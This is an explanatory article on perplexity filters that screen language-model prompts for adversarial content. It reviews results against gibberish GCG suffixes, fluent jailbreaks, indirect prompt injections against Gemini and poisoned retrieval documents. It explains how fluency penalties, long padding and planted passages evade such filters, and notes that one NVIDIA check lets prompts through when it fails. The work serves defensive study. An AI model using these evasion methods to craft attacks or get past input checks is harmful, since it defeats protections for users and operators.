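# Perplexity filters against optimized adversarial prompts: what they show about detecting drift by likelihood

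## Perplexity, the filter and the searches it is tested on

A perplexity filter protects a large language model by scoring how improbable each incoming text is under a language model and flagging the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, both studied such filters in response to a new kind of attack. In this attack, a program searches for a string of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, makes a chatbot comply where it would normally refuse. The filter catches nearly all of these strings because they are so unlike ordinary language, but it misses most attacks that read as normal prose. Researchers still use the filter as a baseline, for instance in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*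 (2026), a comparison of defenses.

Many AI processes search for text that scores well on some objective, and the text they find may be unlike anything the designers had in mind. The filter also bears on whether such text can be detected by its low probability. Adversarial prompts are one of the few areas where researchers have tested this repeatedly and quantitatively.

### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

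A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities. Because the vocabulary includes pieces small enough to spell out any unfamiliar word, every string has a probability, even gibberish. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about three guys standing on a sidewalk, which is far more probable than the same words shuffled.

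The base model is the language model whose probabilities serve as the reference for normal text. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the base model gives it in its context:

$$s_i = -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The unit is the nat. A token that was certain to come next has a surprisal of 0, a token with probability one half has 0.69, and a token with probability one in a thousand has 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the N tokens of a text:

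$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)$$

Dividing by N keeps long texts from looking stranger than short ones just because each added token lowers a text's probability.

Take the four-token text "He opened the door", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| opened | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
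| door | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The surprisals add up to 9.210 and average 2.303, so the perplexity is the exponential of 2.303, which is 10. Suppose "door" is replaced with a token that has a probability of 1 in 50,000, roughly what each token would get if the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of that size. The new token's surprisal is 10.820, which raises the average to 4.605, so changing one of the four tokens raises the perplexity from 10 to 100.

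A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a toy language of three color words. If the model gives all three words equal probability, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3. If it gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the same text has a perplexity of 1.89.

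Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin report three simple models trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which gave one set of test articles perplexities of 962, 170 and 109, depending on whether the model used no preceding words, one or two. Perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. The score also depends on how the text is divided. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using the large version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that many filter studies use as the base model. It scores 19.44 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text, when the text is cut into separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that the model has more context for each prediction.

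### The filter rule

A perplexity filter flags a text x when

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) > \tau$$

for some threshold τ. Papers often state the rule with logarithms, as an average surprisal above ln τ, which is the same thing.

Averaging has an obvious weakness. Suppose that 180 tokens of ordinary text average 3 nats each and 20 tokens of gibberish follow at 8 nats each. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of about 20. With the gibberish attached, the average is 3.5 nats and the perplexity about 33, which is hardly alarming. Windowed perplexity deals with this by taking the worst short stretch of w tokens:

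$$\mathrm{PPL}_w(x) = \max_j \, \exp\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1} s_i\right)$$

In the example, a ten-token window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 2,980. Jain and colleagues split the text into consecutive ten-token chunks, while other studies slide the window one token at a time. The drawback of a short window is that the maximum over windows also picks out high-perplexity stretches of ordinary text, such as a surname, a product code or a line of program.

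Using the filter also requires choosing a base model and a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity with GPT-2, whichever chatbot the prompts targeted. Jain and colleagues used the protected model itself and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. None of those requests triggers the filter, because it is meant to detect odd strings rather than harmful topics.

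In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) calculate perplexity without a neural network. Their base model is a table of how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text. Readers can see which pair of tokens raised the score, and researchers can compare attacks on different chatbots by one standard. They flag a text if any window of eight tokens reaches a perplexity of 38,276, a threshold they chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. This figure is not directly comparable to GPT-2's perplexity of 16 to 19 on Wikipedia, because it is a limit on the worst eight tokens under a crude model, while GPT-2's is an average over a long text under a much better one.

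All these versions assume that adversarial prompts have high enough perplexity for a threshold to separate them from ordinary traffic. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of input defenses, states this assumption explicitly. Whether it holds depends on how the attacker found the prompts.

### Adversarial prompts and the searches that find them

An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make a model behave against its developers' intentions. If the user types it to get around the model's safety training, it is a jailbreak. If a third party plants it in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email, it is an indirect prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes indirect injections in which the attacker tries to make the model send them private data.

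Boreiko and colleagues write the jailbreaker's problem as a search. Given a request r that the model M should refuse, find a text x with the same intent such that

$$J(M(x), r) = 1$$

where J is a judge, usually another language model, that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Most automated searches do not work on J directly. They raise some stand-in that is easier to compute, such as the probability that the answer opens with an agreement to help.

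Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 272 studies in *SoK* and sort attacks first by access (whether the attacker can use only the public interface or also the model's internals) and then by mechanism. For a likelihood test, it matters more what the search optimizes and where its candidate texts come from.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, optimizes a suffix added to the harmful request to make an affirmative answer as probable as possible. It uses the model's gradients to find promising token swaps and can draw on any token in the vocabulary. Random token search has the same kind of objective but tries swaps at random, so it needs no gradients. Boreiko and colleagues test a version called PRS, which also wraps the request in a fixed template. Neither method requires the suffix to read as language, and the typical result is gibberish. The general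 name for such a string is "token-search suffix".

A search can include fluency in its objective. *AutoDAN* (Zhu et al., 2023) also uses gradients, but it builds readable text from scratch and, according to *JailbreakZoo* (2024), penalizes high perplexity along the way.

Beam search keeps a small set of the best texts found so far and extends or alters each of them. Evolutionary search keeps a larger population and mutates and recombines its members. Both kinds of search vary in how readable their results are. The beam search in Google's tests of its Gemini models relies mainly on finding random tokens that happen to work, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on that model family. BEAST, a beam search by Sadasivan and colleagues, stays closer to normal text because it draws its candidates from a language model's predictions. Among evolutionary methods, the genetic algorithm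 of Lapid and colleagues appends bizarre character sequences, as Alon and Kamfonas point out. The one by Liu and colleagues starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes it as balancing effectiveness against readability.

The last family uses another language model to write the prompts. In PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model proposes a prompt, then revises it using the target's answer and a judge's verdict. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, explores several rewrites in parallel and drops the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The objective in these methods omits a fluency term, which is unnecessary because a language model writes every candidate. Fluent attacks include prompts from these methods,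 from searches that preserve readability and from human writers.

Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each developed a method called AutoDAN. *JailbreakZoo* classifies AutoDAN as a gradient-based attack, while *JailbreakRadar* (2024) classifies it as heuristic search with a genetic algorithm. Both are correct because they describe different methods, so a result for "AutoDAN" can't be interpreted unless the author is named.

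### Scores for attacks and for detectors

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that the judge rates harmful. Hong and colleagues stress that this rate describes a whole configuration of model, attack, defense, sample of requests and judge. They found that a low rate can mean the target model was unable to carry out a convoluted request, which is not evidence of safety. The rate also depends on how many tries the attack gets. In the undefended runs of *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, one attack against one target model succeeded 51.67% of the time on a single try and 100% of the time with its full allowance of queries.

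Detecting an attack is different from preventing a successful one, so detection has to be scored separately. Alon and Kamfonas count every prompt written with hostile intent as an attack, whether or not it would have worked, so their filter's score includes catching prompts that would have failed anyway. Jain and colleagues report an attack's success rate separately from the rate at which its prompts pass the filter.

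The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary texts that a detector flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flags are false. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a filter catches every attack while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, about ten of every eleven flagged prompts come from innocent users.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary text. Suppose two attacks have perplexities of 30 and 900, and three ordinary prompts have 15, 40 and 60. The first attack scores higher than one ordinary prompt and the second scores higher than all three. That makes four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the attacks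 tend to be more probable than ordinary text. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly for an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand, because that part of the curve barely affects the total area.

Each of these scores can come from a fixed test, which uses attacks produced without regard to the detector, or from an adaptive test, in which the search uses knowledge of the detector to find attacks that get past it. The same filter can score very differently on the two tests.

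### Likelihood as a sign of drift

Drift occurs when a searched or optimized text, or the behavior it causes, departs from what the base model or its designers would normally produce. For example, a developer might train a model against an automatic grader, or sample a thousand answers and keep the one with the best score, and get a result that scores well for the wrong reasons. If a search has pushed a text far from intended behavior, does the text's likelihood under the base model show it?

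Adversarial prompts are well suited to testing whether likelihood can detect drift. The search that produces them has an explicit objective, and a judge decides by a stated rule, though imperfectly, whether the search reached its goal. The filter computes a perplexity for every text, and collections of ordinary prompts show what values to expect without a search. Boreiko and colleagues describe their test in terms of likelihood too, as a check on whether a jailbreak is likely to occur in the distribution of text. Researchers rarely have any of this information for drift inside a training run, and the run's designers often learn what the search was really optimizing only after it has gone wrong.

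The analogy is loose in several ways, though. The attacker is an outsider who searches over a model's inputs, whereas worries about drift mostly concern a system's own outputs. Shi and colleagues distinguish security, or protection against deliberate manipulation, from safety, or the avoidance of harmful output, which usually involves no outside party. Jailbreak results concern security, and drift is mostly a matter of safety, although Shi and colleagues allow that in the worst case the adversary could be the model itself.

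Attackers also have little reason to write well. Jain and colleagues observe that no person checks what goes into a language model, so an attack gains almost nothing from being inconspicuous, and its length is limited only by how much text the model accepts. The early suffixes may have been gibberish as much because of that freedom as because of how far the search had moved. A model's outputs, by contrast, are samples from a distribution that training has already shaped toward readable text, and often a person or a grader reads them.

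Finally, a prompt filter scores only the prompt, not the behavior it causes. A misspelled question can have high perplexity and still get an ordinary answer, while a well-written paragraph with low perplexity can get the model to give an answer its designers trained it to refuse.

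## Tests on gibberish suffixes and ordinary prompts

In 2023, two early studies ran fixed tests of perplexity filters. They used GCG suffixes as the attacks and ordinary prompts to measure false alarms.

### How many suffixes the filter catches

Jain and colleagues made 20-token GCG suffixes using two open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on both and on three others of similar size (six or seven billion parameters). They also ran the filter on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions. The filter always used probabilities from the model under attack.

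| Model | Attack success, no filter | GCG prompts that pass, whole / windowed | Ordinary prompts flagged, whole / windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 0% / 0% | 11.1% / 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 0% / 0% | 2.7% / 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 0% / 0% | 5.7% / 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 1% / 0% | 4.4% / 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 0% / 0% | 7.6% / 7.1% |

The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the GCG prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter let none through on any model. This result matters most for Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco, where the attack usually worked. On ChatGLM, where the attack succeeded 4% of the time, nearly all the prompts that the filters stopped would have failed anyway.

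Boreiko and colleagues got a similar result with their N-gram filter on ten chat models, including several generations of Meta's Llama. Without the filter, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests on average. With it, the rate fell to between 0% and 3% depending on the model, with a mean of 0.9%. The paper gives this average as 9%, which is actually the sum of the ten rates. PRS, a random token search, succeeded on 89% of requests on average without the filter and on none with it. For PRS prompts aimed at one Llama 2 model, the median N-gram perplexity was about 12 million, more than 300 times the filter's threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* is critical of perplexity filtering but accepts that it works on this class of attack.

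### The cost in false alarms

The problem is in the last column of the table. Jain and colleagues took their thresholds from AdvBench (for the windowed filter, the highest perplexity of any window in its requests), which guarantees zero false alarms on AdvBench. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar rule, setting the threshold just high enough to pass all of its original samples. But a perfect score on the prompts used to set the threshold is weak evidence of how the filter would treat other prompts, and AdvBench consists of short English commands.

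On AlpacaEval, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. Jain and colleagues round this to one in ten and call dropping that many harmless queries "untenable". *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of safeguards for encrypted prompts, reports that Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content, rejected 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts (1.4%), whereas a rate of 6.3% would be about 51.

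The averages also hide large differences between models. The whole-prompt filter raised four times as many false alarms with Vicuna as with Falcon, even though the prompts and the method for setting the threshold were the same. Part of the reason may be that the method relies on a single extreme value. If a model assigns one AdvBench request a very high perplexity, its threshold goes up and more ordinary prompts pass. The windowed filter has its own threshold, so it could flag fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter on ChatGLM and MPT but almost three times as many on Guanaco.

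Jain and colleagues suggest that an operator could send flagged prompts to another defense instead of refusing them. One such defense has a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually destroys the suffix. In their tests, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered performance on ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco. If the operator paraphrased only flagged prompts, most users would be unaffected, and a false alarm would only cause the user's question to be reworded.

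### Perplexity and length together

Alon and Kamfonas tested the filter on a much larger and more varied collection of ordinary text, about 175,000 prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension passages, reasoning problems and programming instructions. They also used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests, and scored both sets with GPT-2.

Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The exceptions include a cluster below 18, about the level of Wikipedia text under GPT-2. These prompts still contained the search's starting string, a punctuation mark repeated 20 times. They did not work as attacks, so Alon and Kamfonas disregarded them, and all the remaining prompts had perplexities above 200. The cluster shows that a meaningless string can have a low perplexity, because after ten copies of the same mark a model assigns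 a high probability to another.

Some ordinary prompts, many of them very short, scored ten times higher than the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas found that single words and short phrases tended to score high, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity, presumably because the calculation starts with the second token. Such messages make sense only as replies, but the filter processed them without the rest of the conversation.

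The overlap led Alon and Kamfonas to add a second feature, the number of tokens in the prompt. They trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, to classify prompts from perplexity and length. To compare it with a plain threshold they used the F2 score, which in terms of counts is

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A missed attack therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm. The best plain threshold turned out to be about 1,000.

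| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made only | Machine-made attacks caught, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | about 359 | about 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 334 | about 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | about 1 |

Alon and Kamfonas report the two F2 columns and the figure of 355, and the other counts are reconstructed from the F2 scores. Each rule has two scores, one that includes the test set's 23 human-written attacks and one that leaves them out. If the rule catches none of those attacks, the two scores determine the remaining counts up to rounding. On these estimates, a threshold of 1,000 flags about 0.2% of ordinary prompts and a threshold of 400 flags about 1%. Both rates are far below the 6.3% that Jain and colleagues found, which shows how much the result depends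 on the base model, the threshold and the choice of ordinary prompts.

The same arithmetic helps resolve a contradiction in the paper. Alon and Kamfonas write in their analysis that all the attacks the classifier missed were human-written, but in their table of results they list 23 human-written misses and four machine-made ones. In a figure caption, they attribute only the "overwhelming majority" of errors to human-written prompts. The table is probably right, because four machine-made misses and one false alarm give exactly the reported F2 scores of 94.2% and 99.1%. With no machine-made misses, no number of false alarms gives both scores.

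The classifier caught 355 of 359 attacks with almost no false alarms, an excellent result, but one that applies to a narrow set of attacks. Every GCG prompt in the study combined a fairly short request with a suffix of roughly fixed length, so the attacks occupied a small region on a plot of perplexity against length. Ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were mostly shorter. The classifier could separate the two groups by learning where that region was, which depended partly on how Alon and Kamfonas had configured the search. They also made about 20 suffixes for each request and describe no step to prevent prompts built on the same request from appearing in both the training and test sets. The score therefore measures how well the classifier recognizes more output from the same search.

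It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts.

### Why a long prompt can hide a suffix

Length also matters because ordinary text dilutes a suffix's effect on the average, and a formula shows how quickly. Suppose a prompt consists of an ordinary part with *m* tokens and perplexity P₁, followed by a suffix with *k* tokens and perplexity P₂, measured in context. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then

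$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{m \ln P_1 + k \ln P_2}{m + k}\right)$$

This is a weighted average of the two parts on a logarithmic scale. With the suffix held at 20 tokens, each token added to the ordinary part pulls the total toward P₁. Suppose that ordinary tokens average 3 nats and suffix tokens average 9:

| Ordinary tokens | Suffix tokens | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of a window on the suffix |
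|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 403 | 8,103 |
| 80 | 20 | 66.7 | 8,103 |
| 480 | 20 | 25.5 | 8,103 |
| 980 | 20 | 22.6 | 8,103 |

Without any suffix, the ordinary text has a perplexity of 20.1. A filter that scores the whole prompt could easily catch the suffix after a 20-token request. To catch it after 480 tokens, the filter would need a threshold below 25.5, which many harmless prompts exceed.

The formula also partly explains why plain thresholds worked in the early tests. The requests were short, so the suffix made up a large share of each prompt. If a 20-token request averages 3 nats per token, a 20-token suffix averaging 10.8 nats per token brings the whole prompt to a perplexity of 1,000. That average is about the surprisal of a token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000. If such a prompt is typical of the study, most of the GCG suffixes had about the same surprisal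 under GPT-2 as random tokens.

Dilution most affects applications that put long documents into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, several thousand tokens of ordinary text may surround the adversarial string. A windowed filter avoids this problem, but a long document has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If one window in 10,000 of ordinary text exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, a prompt with five windows has about a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a document with 500 has about a 5% chance. A threshold that suits chat messages may be too strict for documents.

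### Code and other languages

A base model gives high perplexity to text that was rare in its training data, whether or not a search produced it. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so it is unsurprising that code, formulas and foreign words were among the high-perplexity ordinary prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's data. Alon and Kamfonas give no false alarm rates for these categories.

Boreiko and colleagues report how often their N-gram filter flags prompts in different languages. They tested it on 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, translated into 12 languages. The requests are plainly worded and contain no adversarial string, so every flag is a false alarm for a detector of gibberish.

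| Language | Script | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Latin | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | Latin | 60.3% |
| Polish | Latin | 52.3% |
| Czech | Latin | 51.7% |
| French | Latin | 37.7% |
| German | Latin | 29.0% |
| Spanish | Latin | 26.3% |
| Turkish | Latin | 17.3% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.0% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.3% |
| English (original) | Latin | 0.3% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.0% |
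| Korean | Korean | 0.0% |

The threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary text in the reference collection pass. The filter flagged one request in 300 in English, but more than two-thirds in Finnish. The reference collection is officially English-only, although some text in other languages evidently got in.

Boreiko and colleagues explain the differences by morphology, meaning how many forms a word can take. They class Finnish, Hungarian, Czech, Polish, Turkish and Russian as morphologically difficult, with an average false alarm rate of 41.8%, and the other six languages as simple, with an average of 15.5%. But morphology can't fully explain the differences, because Russian has a rich system of endings and almost no false alarms, while French, which they class as simple, has more than twice as many as Turkish. Script fits the results better, since every language with a false alarm rate of 1% or less,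 apart from English, uses a non-Latin script.

A likely explanation is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The filter uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which was designed mainly for English and tends to break text in other scripts into single characters or even bytes. Pairs of these pieces recur constantly, so a model based only on pairs assigns them high probability. Finnish words, by contrast, break into fragments of Latin letters that rarely occur together in English. If this is right, the zero for Chinese isn't evidence that the filter works on Chinese text. Gibberish in Chinese characters might pass as easily as a normal sentence, but the experiment didn't include any.

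These rates apply to one N-gram filter, and a neural base model trained on many languages should do better in Finnish. Still, the 99.9% figure shows how little an operator can learn about a particular group of users from a general false alarm rate. The English evidence is also incomplete. Boreiko and colleagues checked their threshold on a separate set of 27,630 instructions, but they used only prompts of at least 16 tokens. This excluded the very short prompts that gave Alon and Kamfonas so much trouble.

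### How many flags are real attacks

For an operator, the practical matter is what to conclude from a flag. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 carries a token-search suffix, and the filter catches every one but also flags 6.3% of ordinary prompts, as in Jain and colleagues' test. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag all 100 attacks and about 6,290 of the 99,900 ordinary prompts. About 1.6% of the flagged prompts would be attacks, compared with about 9% in the earlier example with a 1% false alarm rate.

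The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Boreiko and colleagues aimed for that rate, and it seems achievable for English. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the same filter would raise about 99 false alarms for every correct flag.

The rate per prompt also understates the nuisance to users. At 6.3%, someone who sends 20 ordinary prompts has a 73% chance of triggering the filter at least once, if the prompts are independent. In practice the flags would be spread less evenly, since someone who writes in English prose might never trigger the filter, while a programmer or a Finnish speaker might trigger it constantly. Jain and colleagues also suggest using the filter as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users. Repeated flags from one account are better evidence of malice than a single flag, but an innocent user whose normal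 writing has high perplexity under the base model would also produce them.

### Perplexity filters in current software

Perplexity filtering is currently available in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to applications built on language models. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) is a guide to testing such checks. NVIDIA's documentation page for the library, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes two rules based on perplexity, both of which use the large version of GPT-2. Developers have to add these rules to the configuration to use them.

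One rule for prompts of more than 20 words computes the perplexity of the beginning and end separately and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. Ordinary text in the middle therefore can't lower the score of a suffix. NVIDIA reports that the rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of ordinary ones.

If those rates held in practice, about 71% of flags would be correct with one attack per 1,000 prompts, which would solve most of the base-rate problem. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 GCG prompts, so the rule was certain to catch 49 of them. NVIDIA measured the false positive rate on a mixture of public English data sets. It warns that the rule is intended only for English and will produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code, but doesn't say how many. Since many applications of language models now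 involve code, the false positive rate on code may matter more than the published rate for English.

The other rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. Unlike a standard perplexity filter, it is more likely to flag a prompt when perplexity is low. A prompt with a perplexity of 20 triggers the rule once its length passes about 1,800, while one with a perplexity of 1,000 would need a length of about 90,000. The rule is therefore useless against typical GCG prompts and seems better suited to long jailbreaks in fluent prose.

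In NVIDIA's data, the median ratio of length to perplexity was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other prompts, so the jailbreaks were longer, more predictable or both. But the two groups overlap heavily. At the default threshold, which is the mean ratio for jailbreaks, the rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 0.4% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found some mislabeled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The rule apparently has trouble distinguishing such instructions from jailbreaks that are also long and carefully written.

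NVIDIA's older guide, *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, gives the same two default thresholds. According to the current page, if the separate server that runs the check fails or takes too long, the library lets the prompt through and returns no error to the caller. In NVIDIA's timing tests, the check took an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor when run in a container.

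Other tools look for gibberish or jailbreaks without a perplexity threshold. The toolkit LLM Guard includes a gibberish scanner, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* describes as a trained model that flags nonsensical input. NeMo Guardrails offers a trained jailbreak detector alongside its two perplexity rules, and NVIDIA's model page, *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, lists the detector as ready for commercial use.

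Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) present the research behind that detector in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They observe that jailbreaks and other prompts have quite similar distributions of words and short word sequences, which would make them hard to tell apart with a likelihood test. Their detector instead converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and classifies it with a random forest, another method that combines decision trees. Most of the jailbreaks in their training data were prompts that people had shared online.

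On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from online communities, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of other prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts that includes some jailbreaks, it missed 81% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.2% of other prompts. Using meaning instead of likelihood let the detector find many jailbreaks written in ordinary language, but its performance still depended heavily on how closely new prompts resembled its training data.

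## Tests on fluent attacks

The filter's good results in 2023 came from tests on attacks that did not have to be readable. That year, Zhu and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on GCG and on AutoDAN, their own method for generating fluent attacks. The filter blocked every GCG attempt and none of the AutoDAN ones. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier had also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. The chatbots in those studies are now several generations old, but later evaluations by defenders have found the same difference between unreadable and fluent attacks.

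### How a prompt comes to be fluent

One way to get readable text out of a search is to penalize improbable text in the objective. In general form, such a search looks for a prompt x that maximizes

$$F(x) = A(x) - \lambda \ln \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

where A measures how close the prompt comes to making the model comply and λ is the price of each nat of average surprisal. Suppose that swapping one token would raise A by 0.5 and the average surprisal by 0.8 nats. With λ at 0.5, the swap costs 0.4 and the search accepts it. With λ at 1, it costs 0.8 and the search rejects it. At zero the penalty disappears, and the search can end in gibberish. Zhu and colleagues' method uses a penalty of this kind. The penalty lowers perplexity only until a further reduction would cost too much in A, so the text may still be a little odd, especially to a base model other than the one that computes the penalty.

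PAIR and TAP produce fluent prompts because a language model writes them, and such text can be more probable than most human writing. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it samples from those probabilities, the average surprisal is 0.80 nats. A person who picks each word equally often averages 1.42 nats. Human writers choose words for reasons that the model's probabilities don't reflect, so their text tends to have higher perplexity.

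Jailbreaks that people write by hand should have about the same perplexity as other human prose. Users do search for effective prompts, by trying many and sharing the ones that work, but every prompt they try is ordinary writing to begin with.

### Readable and unreadable injections against Gemini

Shi and colleagues give the most direct comparison, since they tested a perplexity filter on indirect injections that different search methods produced against the same models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Beam search produced the unreadable injections. TAP and Actor Critic produced the readable ones, and in both methods a second model writes and revises the injection. The filter had a false alarm rate of 1%.

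| Search | Text it produces | Injections caught, Flash | Injections caught, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Unreadable | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

On Flash, the filter caught its 75% with no false alarms. A looser threshold might have caught some of the readable injections, but with more false alarms.

The samples may have been small, since both beam search figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which would fit a test with as few as 16 injections per search. A filter that catches 15% of readable injections would have a 7% chance of catching none in a sample of 16. But the filter caught none in all four tests, which covered two searches on each of two models, so a true rate as high as 15% is unlikely.

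The beam search results are also weaker than the near-perfect scores against GCG. One possible reason is that an injection needs a readable instruction, which dilutes any random tokens the search adds.

Gemini 1.5 is an old model, but its age matters less here than it would for an attack success rate, because the filter scores the injection, not the model's response. In later results that Shi and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0, the best injection still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter in place. Google DeepMind's (2025) public summary of the work lists perplexity filters among the baseline defenses that showed promise against basic attacks, but how well the perplexity filter worked depended heavily on which basic attack was used.

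### Planted documents that look more ordinary than real ones

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) presents an attack that plants documents to degrade answers without causing an outright refusal, and tests whether perplexity would expose those documents. The base model was Llama 2. The collections were NQ, built from questions people typed into a search engine; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article; and FiQA, which covers finance.

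| Collection | Real passages | Planted passages | AUROC, high perplexity suspicious | AUROC, low perplexity suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 495 | 275 | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| HotpotQA | 477 | 236 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| FiQA | 488 | 275 | 0.197 | 0.803 |

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports the first AUROC column, and the second is one minus the first. On NQ, the filter was barely better than guessing. On FiQA, perplexity ranked the two groups the wrong way round, since a randomly chosen planted passage had higher perplexity than a real one only about one time in five. Planted passages there had an average perplexity of 11.4 (standard deviation 1.9), while real ones averaged 20.1 (standard deviation 13.9). A threshold of 16 would flag many real passages and hardly any planted ones.

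Reversing the rule to flag text that is too predictable would give an AUROC of 0.803 on FiQA but only 0.240 on HotpotQA, where attack text tends to have higher perplexity. An operator would need examples of the attack to know in advance which direction applies to a given collection. Flagging high perplexity everywhere would give an average AUROC of 0.50 over the three collections. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* rejects the reversed rule for a different reason, which is that it would penalize the most reliable legitimate passages.

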